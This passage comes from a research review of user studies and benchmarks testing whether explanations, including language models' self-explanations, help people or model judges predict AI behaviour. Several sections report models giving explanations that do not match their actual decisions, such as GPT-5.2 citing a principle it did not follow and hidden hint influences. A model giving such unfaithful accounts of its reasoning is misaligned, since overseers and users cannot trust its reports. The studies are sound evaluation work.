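- Prototype showed the most similar of a set of stored examples. It needs its own network, which classifies each input by its closest example.
- Composite combined the other four.

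In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The counterfactual test also had one round without explanations and one with them.

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It groups the same 2,166 responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

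| | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
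| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, one for LIME with personal records and the other for prototypes in the counterfactual test. With 20 estimates, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation helped. But the intervals are so wide that most of these explanations could have raised accuracy by 10 points without the experiment detecting it.

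In one case, the explanations did not indicate that changing a sentence would flip the network's rating. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated an altered version as negative after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", among other changes. Anchor's rule consisted only of the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the altered version. LIME gave three of the altered words such small weights that people had no reason to expect the rating to flip. After people saw explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

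The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network had made its decision. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for personal records. Ratings may therefore have had no relation to accuracy. Composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions on either kind of data.

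### Showing people the model itself

LIME only approximates a neural network, so when its explanations don't help, the approximation may be the reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of apartments with the help of a linear model.

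Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had one with eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group saw a "clear" model with its weights displayed, and half saw a black box. The researchers made the two-feature and eight-feature models agree on the price of nearly every apartment, so the groups differed only in what they saw. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the price the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

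People predicted the output of the clear two-feature model most accurately. Their average error was $129,000 smaller than that of the worst group, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. The group with the clear eight-feature model did worst, even though these participants could see the weights and could have calculated the price. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, but it happened in both experiments.

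Predicting the model well did not lead people to follow it more when it was right. For ordinary apartments, the price estimates of people who saw the clear two-feature model were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature black box. Participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

A clear model also made people worse at catching one of its mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this price than people with a black box. Those with the clear two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average.

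Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. People shown a black-box model wrongly assumed that it would account for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price, and they had that lower figure in front of them when they made their own estimate. The visible weights may also have distracted people from the layout.

In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of clear models disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to guess what price the model would predict. People with a clear model again corrected it less, unless a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Having to guess the model's prediction therefore cannot fully explain the disadvantage, and distraction looks more likely.

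A loan officer who can predict the bank's model perfectly may likewise overlook a typing error in an application.

### Practice with live feedback

A linear model can also be far too large to hold in mind. Arora and colleagues trained one to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones using a weight for each word. They also trained a classifier based on BERT, an early neural language model. Both classifiers were right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for people, so participants could not predict their output well by judging the reviews themselves.

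The 173 participants got much more practice than Hase and Bansal's students. They first guessed how the model had classified a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident. They could see the model's output change as they typed. The 20 training reviews also had highlights showing which words mattered, and participants got a test review without highlights after every two training reviews. In 90 minutes, each person saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

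| Model and explanation | Correct predictions | Fall in the model's confidence on test reviews | Test reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no explanation | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear model, its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, no explanation | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
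| BERT, weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT, the same weights and 40 telltale words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved predictions, not even the linear model's weights, which accurately describe how it works. Accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. But participants saw the weights only as highlights in individual reviews, and only after making each prediction. The experiment therefore tested what people learned and remembered from the weights, while the apartment experiments tested whether people could use weights they were looking at.

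Some explanations did help people change the classifier's output. The most useful came from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, which agreed with BERT on 88% of reviews. Participants who also saw the 20 words most typical of each class flipped the prediction on more than twice as many test reviews as those without explanations. The benefit of the linear model's own weights is less certain, because the paper describes the extra 3-point fall in confidence as significant but gives an interval that includes zero (−0.2 to 6.0).

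Editing a review is easier than predicting the classifier's output because one word that pushes the output in the right direction may be enough, while prediction requires weighing all the words against each other. Similarly, a loan applicant might know that paying off a debt will help, but not whether a model with 500 features will approve the loan.

### Where to look and what to look for

Results for image classifiers were more encouraging. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six attribution methods that produce heatmaps, with 1,150 participants and three pairs of classes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new ones. They saw heatmaps only on the images they studied, which they could look back at during the test.

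The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Images | Without heatmaps | With the best heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 75.2% | 85.0% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% |

The best method also varied. Saliency was among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves but among the most useful for leaves, and only SmoothGrad helped significantly with both. Another group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model and were 94% to 102% as accurate as people who saw no heatmaps, so the gains did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

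Colin and colleagues explain the differences by noting that a heatmap shows people where to look in an image but not what to look for. The husky model had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and most people can tell snow from grass once a heatmap highlights the background. With the foxes, a heatmap might highlight the ears without showing whether their shape or width matters.

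To test this idea, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. Heatmaps were less useful when the regions looked more alike. With only three pairs of classes, though, some other difference between the pairs could explain this result.

They also scored each method's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. Methods that scored higher were no more useful, and may have been slightly less so. This is less surprising given that the scores are only proxies for faithfulness and that the methods' heatmaps also looked different.

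### Controlling how faithful an explanation is

Studies with people are hard to scale, and by 2026 some researchers were using language models instead of human participants, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes. But two large experiments with people also appeared that year. In one, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly varied how faithful the explanations were.

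The researchers generated wavy lines of 200 points, each with a peak or a valley 30 points wide added at a random place. A simulated AI labelled a line Class A if the added feature was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to know which one determined the class. The researchers made the heatmap less faithful by shifting it partly off the added peak or valley. The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for 20 more with heatmaps but no feedback.

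| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly affected how well people did. Even when 21 of the heatmap's 30 points (70%) were correct, people did little better than guessing. The difference in performance between 85% and 100% faithfulness is uncertain, so the experiment does not show whether small improvements in faithfulness help.

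Of the 51 participants shown a perfect heatmap, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. This fits what Colin and colleagues found with the foxes. Because every participant saw a heatmap, the experiment does not measure how much better people predict with one than without.

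The experiment also distinguished predicting the classifier's output from knowing its rule. Of the 23 people who predicted well, 12 described the rule correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the 11 who didn't describe it correctly may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned to match shapes to classes without realizing it. In the Verhagen framework, a system must be understandable to be predictable, so people who predict well without knowing the rule would be evidence against the framework.

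Participants' sense that they understood the AI was again a poor guide to whether they did. In the group with the least faithful heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though only 2 of 48 could state the rule. Ratings of understanding correlated with accuracy to some extent when the heatmaps were perfect, and hardly at all otherwise.

### Rules or weights

The other experiment compared two kinds of simple model as explanations. Earlier comparisons had produced conflicting results on whether people predict better from rules or from weights. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people either a small decision tree, a linear model with up to six weights, or a random mixture of the two. Each described a neural network that classified wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible, and each agreed with the network on 90% of the test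 cases. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people could not use what they already knew about wine or mushrooms.

Participants made 40 forward predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory. With the tree in view, they were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. From memory, both figures fell to 63.9%. People shown weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, which suggests that weights are easier to remember than the tree.

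Neither trees nor weights were better overall. For mushrooms, people predicted better when they could see the tree than when they could see the weights (78.7% against 65.6%). For wine, people who had learned the weights predicted better from memory than those who had learned the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this is partly because the mushroom data contain more sudden jumps, which suit a tree, while the wine data are closer to linear.

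Participants then had to change one feature so that the network's output would flip, which is the version of counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. People who had the tree tended to make small changes, probably because they were aiming just past one of its thresholds, but the network's output did not flip at exactly the same values as the tree's. An explanation can thus match a model's output in nine cases out of ten and still mislead people about what would change the decision, which is often what a refused applicant most needs to know.

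### Predicting the model and deciding well

Many other user studies measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. People can decide better without being able to predict the model, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether explanations help people predict it. Meta-analyses of such studies find that people do better with an AI that comes with explanations than on their own, but that the explanations add little to the benefit of the AI's advice. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, similarly found that people's performance depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and little on the explanations.

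The content of an explanation can still matter. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people scored significantly higher with explanations they could act on, though some comparisons, including one with a group that got no explanations, were not significant. A survey alone would not have shown this benefit, because participants' answers did not distinguish these explanations from placebos with no useful content.

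### Why the results differ

In the blocks game, people were already accurate enough without explanations that there was little room for improvement. Starting accuracy explains few of the differences in how much explanations helped across classifiers, however. Without explanations, people predicted about 60% to 63% of outputs correctly for film reviews, foxes, and huskies and wolves, but the best explanations added about 4 percentage points for film reviews, nothing for foxes and 21 points for huskies and wolves. These gains come from the best of several methods, so they probably overstate the benefit of a typical explanation.

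The difficulty of the rule seems more important. Snow in the background is easy to notice and to look for in the next photograph. Fake hotel reviews differ from genuine ones in many small ways, and no single word is enough to tell them apart. The features also have to recur. Every personal record lists the same few facts, such as age and education, so what people learn from one record may apply to the next. But a word that LIME highlights in one film review may not appear in another. This may be why LIME helped with records and not with reviews, though Hase and Bansal did not test that idea.

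Which type of explanation helps depends mainly on the task. Heatmaps helped when people could see for themselves what was important in the highlighted region. Decision trees helped when the model classified mushrooms, and feature weights helped when it classified wine. A list of telltale words helped people edit hotel reviews but not predict how the model would classify them. No method was best across these experiments, so a bank could not assume that a method from the literature would work for its own applicants.

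More practice does not seem to help when people cannot use an explanation. Arora and colleagues' participants practised for an hour and a half with live feedback and still predicted little better than chance. When explanations did help, they helped quickly. In the husky experiment, people with the best heatmaps were right 78% of the time after studying five images and 84% after fifteen. Baer and colleagues' participants with perfect heatmaps beat chance on average by the seventh practice line.

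People also have trouble remembering explanations. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the explanations until the test, and people in the wine and mushroom experiment scored 11 to 15 points lower when they couldn't see the tree. Letting people keep the explanation may help more than giving them extra examples. All of these experiments used short sessions with students or online workers, so they are weak evidence of how well a loan officer could predict a model after using it every day for a year.

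### Whether a simple, visible model is an understood one

The clear eight-feature price model should count as simulatable in Lipton's sense, because calculating its price takes only eight multiplications and a few additions. Yet the participants who could see this model were the least accurate at predicting its price. Most of them probably estimated the price instead of calculating it, whereas Lipton's test concerns what people could do with a model.

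People also made mistakes with models that require no arithmetic. Anyone who followed Bin Rawshan and colleagues' decision trees perfectly would have matched the network on 90% of cases. If participants were equally likely to err on every case, their scores imply they misread the tree about one time in seven for mushrooms and one time in five for wine. All of them had passed a short comprehension test, which another 300 people had failed.

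The assumption that people can predict a model's output once they know its rule holds for very small models, such as one with two features, but becomes unreliable for models only slightly larger. A bank can expect most applicants to predict its decisions if the rule is a single limit on debt, but not if it publishes eight weights. In that case, it might do better to offer a calculator that applies them.

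Visible models are still useful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that people can check a visible model for information it should not use, such as race, and can find its errors more easily. They could see that their own model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for every bathroom, so they were able to invent an apartment whose price it would get wrong.

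## Experiments with language models that explain themselves

The classifiers in the previous section needed a separate method, such as LIME, to explain them. A language model can write explanations of its own answers, but these may not describe how it reached them. Researchers therefore compare the explanations with the model's later behaviour.

### Testing a model against its own words

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) designed a test that several later studies adapt. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Language models then use the explanation to write related questions. A person predicts from the explanation how the first model will answer them, and the researchers compare the predictions with the model's actual answers.

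In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

Chen and colleagues score explanations on two measures. Precision is the share of correct inferences among the related questions that the explanation settles. Generality is how varied those questions are:

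$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity between pairs of questions}$$

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", and the related questions are whether penguins, sparrows, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation doesn't settle the question about bats, so the researchers drop that question. For the other three, a reader infers that the model will answer "yes". If it answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins and ostriches, precision is one third, even though all its answers are right. If the three pairs of questions have similarity scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, generality is 0.3. The explanation "eagles and sparrows can fly" would have perfect precision but settle only the question about sparrows.

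Readers have to stick to what the explanation implies and use their own general knowledge only to fill gaps. This makes readers' inferences more consistent. However, a model that explains itself accurately can score lower if it has a false belief that the reader doesn't share.

On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and GPT-3.5's about 77%. In a check that made models justify the answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was were almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01 to 0.02), so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

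Both models are now obsolete. The design is still a problem because nobody made predictions without explanations, so the precision scores have no baseline.

### Explaining summaries and medical advice

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether the output contained what the explanation had led readers to expect. GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into small parts, such as "the key event" and "quotes". If a new article contained all of these parts, precision was the share of them that appeared in the model's summary. For medical questions, the new question had to mention the same patient details, and precision was the share of the original suggestions that the model repeated.

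| Task | When the model explained | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the summary | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the summary | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the suggestion | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | After the suggestion | 0.26 | 0.59 |

A larger automated evaluation of three models found the same gap between the tasks. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that explanations work better for tasks that depend on skill than for those that depend on knowledge. A model can summarize most articles in much the same way, but one extra detail about a patient, such as a new caffeine supplement, can completely change its advice.

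The instructions to the models may account for part of the gap. For news, the researchers asked for abstract explanations that left out all details of the article. A reader told to expect "the key event" will be right about almost any competent summary, whichever system wrote it. The medical scores are also less reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of those explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. Explanations matched later outputs better for summaries, but as in the 2023 study, nobody predicted the outputs without explanations, so the results don't show how much the explanations helped.

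### How much explanations add

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) compared predictions of a language model's answers made with and without explanations, and found that explanations gave no overall benefit. Their benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions on 12 safety-related topics, such as hiring decisions and power seeking. They chose questions without an objective answer so that knowing the facts would not be enough to predict the model's answers. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions and the model's answers, with or without explanations, and then estimated how likely the model was to answer "yes" to a new question.

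Neither the models' own reasons nor three other kinds of explanation reliably improved GPT-4's estimates. GPT-4 was able to use a good explanation, though. When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 the formula's weights, the average error (the KL divergence between estimated and actual probabilities) fell from 0.54 to 0.16. Ten people who did part of the test got no clear overall benefit from explanations either, and predicted less accurately than GPT-4. But the two language models being predicted had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and may have given poor explanations.

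Mayne and colleagues got better results in 2026 with 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models read short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign, and gave a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted each model's judgement on a second case that differed in at most two features. Explanations from all 18 models reduced the predictors' errors, by between 11% and 37%.

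The benefit depended heavily on the subject. On average, explanations removed 43% of prediction errors about diabetes but only 6% in dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the vehicle continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue straight again, and would not have learned that the pedestrians' sex mattered.

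Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after seeing 5% to 15% of explanations. Some errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor could have removed 78% of the errors. The model's explanations removed 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the errors that remained.

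### Self-knowledge or useful hints

A predictor might benefit from any sensible remarks about a case, no matter who wrote them. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model being predicted | Errors removed by its own explanations | Errors removed by another family's explanations |
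|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped more than those borrowed from other models, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit did not require self-knowledge.

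This makes it harder to justify Mayne and colleagues' use of the gain as a measure of faithfulness. One model's explanation can correctly describe another's decision if both weigh the facts in the same way. An explanation could also help because it contains information about heart disease that the predictor had overlooked.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a similar pattern with three small open-weight models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the accuracy of these predictions.

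| Explanation | Gain, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Feature attribution that a language model reworded | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word or phrase that most influenced the answer | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The reworded attributions were more fluent than the fixed template, which only named the most influential sentence, but they helped much less. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, though again much of the benefit carried over to predicting other models. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy in predicting Llama by 24.0 points and in predicting the other two models by an average of 18.2 points.

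Some of the gain may come from answer leakage. In one case where the reasoning helped, the new question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without the reasoning, GPT-5 mini expected the model to give a date. With it, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. But the reasoning, as printed in the paper, nearly gives the answer away because it includes the fact that the passage does not mention the Eastern office. The researchers also trained smaller models to imitate the original ones, and step-by-step reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently helped. They consider this result harder to attribute to leakage alone.

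Reasoning before the answer is not always better than explaining afterwards. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference on questions that models had to answer from their own knowledge, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found the same. Reasoning first may have an advantage only in tasks like reading comprehension, where the reasoning picks out facts from a passage that also bear on the next question.

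### People gained much less than model judges

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested how well people and language models could predict the behaviour of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The starting questions came from the dataset of yes-or-no questions that Chen and colleagues had used.

The researchers suspected that results depend on how the follow-up questions are made. They had three language models write some of the questions and made others using four kinds of edit based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. One edit, for example, changes the quantifier in "Do all birds fly?" to give "Do some birds fly?" In the human part of the study, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to 100 questions of each type.

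| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An "if" clause denies an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier or similar word changed | 82% | 84% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

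The overall gain of 2 points amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Their written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but helped little when the new question changed a condition the explanation did not mention. Some participants switched from a right prediction to a wrong one after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

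Explanations seemed to help the language models that acted as judges far more than they helped people. They raised accuracy by about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 31 points for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

The scoring of skipped questions greatly affects how much explanations appear to help. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo made predictions on follow-up questions written by GPT-4, with and without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. It answered 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them, and its answers were right 84% and 88% of the time. Counting every skipped question as wrong gives overall scores of 48% and 81%, a gain of 33 points. Coin-toss guesses on the skipped questions would have raised the scores to about 69% and 85%, a gain of 16 points. People gained 1 point on questions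 of this type.

The published averages also need some caution, because in a few rows the judge has more correct answers than total answers. Explanations did clearly make the judges less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. This effect was strongest when a language model had written the question and the original answer was wrong.

The judge and the human participants made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but everyone in that study followed the same rule about what an explanation implies. A model may be able to replace people in checking what a sentence implies but still be a poor guide to what people will predict when they have to guess.

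### Judges that bypass the explanation

A model judge can also predict well without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, investigates this with text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. The judges saw feature attributions, descriptions of concepts the classifier had learned, or reasons written by a separate language model. Because the classifiers did not explain themselves, the study is relevant to self-explanation only for what it found about the judges.

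In its main test, the researchers removed the explanations and gave judges only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a judge that always named the correct class would agree with it 50% of the time. But on several datasets, judges agreed with it more than 70% of the time. To do so, they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, without seeing any of its outputs.

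Adding examples and explanations left most predictions unchanged. The quality of the explanations seemed to matter little. One method linked the class "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another indicated only that words such as "professor" counted against that class. Judges scored 71.2% with either method on the set of professions that included dentists. Telling a judge to reproduce the classifier's output even when the judge disagreed with it generally lowered the judge's score.

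Explanations helped three of the four judges, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. The gains were clearest for classes that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a judge could not easily solve the task alone. The researchers conclude that judges rely mainly on what they already know about the task. All the judges were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so larger models may use explanations more.

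ConSim, a 2025 method by some of the same researchers, renames the classes "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on to prevent this shortcut, so the judge has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. But if an explanation reveals that Class 1 is "surgeon", the judge can go back to solving the task itself. The researchers tested a dummy explanation that only named the class, and it beat every real concept-based method. This makes ConSim's rankings of explanation methods less reliable, since a high rank may reflect how well a method gives away the labels.

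Among the studies of self-explanation, scores without a baseline are the easiest to doubt. Chen and colleagues reported a precision of 92% to 93% for GPT-4's explanations of which of two replies people would prefer, with GPT-4 also serving as the judge. As the judge, GPT-4 may have made many of its predictions by choosing the better reply, without relying on the explanations. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured are more reliable because their study had a baseline. If their judges tended to overlook explanations, the explanations would be more useful than the measured gains suggest. The same tendency could have hidden a benefit of explanations in ALMANACS, although GPT-4's success with the simple formula makes that less likely.

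Another remedy is to choose questions where the judge cannot predict the model's answer by answering the question itself. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) kept related questions on which the judge and the model disagreed about the correct answer. They then trained models to write reasoning that helped the judge predict the models' answers. On these questions, training improved the judge's accuracy by only about 2 points.

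Training worked much better on a narrower problem. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and tested whether the judge could tell from the model's reasoning that the hint had changed its answer. After training, the judge's score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by about 35 points. The improvement did not extend to hints that argued against an answer. It seems easier to train a model to admit one kind of influence than to give reasons that generally predict its behaviour.

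### What to call a model that explains itself

An explanation can be faithful, help a person predict the model's behaviour, or help another model predict it, and evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

If calling a language model explainable means that it gives the reasons or causes behind its outputs, then faithfulness matters most. GPT-5.2's principle about the vehicle had the form of a reason but did not govern its choices, so producing reasons on request is not enough. An explanation that improves predictions of a model's behaviour is some evidence of faithfulness, but the evidence is weaker when another model's explanation helps nearly as much. A better test is whether the model's own explanation improves predictions more than another model's does. By that test, the models that Mayne and colleagues studied were only slightly explainable.

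Understandability depends on what a user knows, so researchers need evidence about people before they can call a model understandable, and that evidence is thin. Both experiments that compared people's predictions with and without a language model's own reasons found little or no overall gain, though participants' confidence still rose in one of them. Even a larger gain would not prove that people understood the model, since some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted a classifier well while being wrong about the rule it followed.

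If explanations improve only a model judge's predictions, that alone supports neither label, but it can be useful in practice. If a bank used a language model to assess loans, a second model could read the reasons for each refusal, predict the decision on a slightly altered application, and flag cases where the lending model decided otherwise. This could catch many reasons that are inconsistent with the lending model's decisions, even if applicants couldn't predict those decisions themselves.

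## Experiments that predict behaviour from a model's internals

Researchers with a copy of a neural network can record every number it computes. Interpretability research uses this access to identify the internal components and computations that produce the network's output. Its best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, say this branch aims to find out how language models carry out specific behaviours, and that progress is still hard to measure.

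The name "interpretability" can be confusing, because the field's findings don't necessarily make a system more interpretable to its users. If researchers traced a loan model's refusals to 40 artificial neurons, that wouldn't help an applicant understand a refusal.

Researchers in this field usually test a finding by altering a component of the network and checking whether the output changes as they expected. They less often test whether the finding predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs. *Position* (2026) warns that explanations can create an illusion of understanding if researchers check them only on the kind of data that produced them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. Suppose a translation model has a neuron that makes it choose masculine words in Spanish, and every doctor in the researchers' data is a man. The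 researchers cannot tell whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men until they try sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a situation of this kind on purpose. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules could produce the right labels. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ of $n$, a nested string satisfies

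$$o(n) = c(n) \quad \text{and} \quad o(j) \ge c(j) \ \text{for every } j$$

The string "())(" has two brackets of each type, so the counting rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because two of its first three brackets are closing ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could label them all correctly by learning either rule. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it is given later.

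The networks now gave different answers. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this shortcut on the familiar strings, because it mislabels many of them.

### Forecasting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues used how each network processed familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. A Transformer contains attention heads, which set how much weight each earlier symbol gets. In some networks, one head gave brackets either more weight than all the others or less if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones by that point in the string. In "())(", this happens at the third bracket. The researchers guessed that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule, since the head tracks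 what that rule depends on.

They counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had no such head, so the forecast missed them.

The researchers also made forecasts for held-out networks and compared them with forecasts from two other sources. One was a statistical model trained on 15 summary numbers about attention, such as the largest weight. The other used only the training settings: the number of layers, the number of heads, and the strength of a penalty on large weights. The table gives the probability that a forecast ranks a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

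| Basis of the forecast | Held-out networks | Held-out networks with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 15 attention numbers | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When networks were trained with familiar settings, those settings predicted their behaviour best, partly because one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Attention was a better predictor only when the settings were new.

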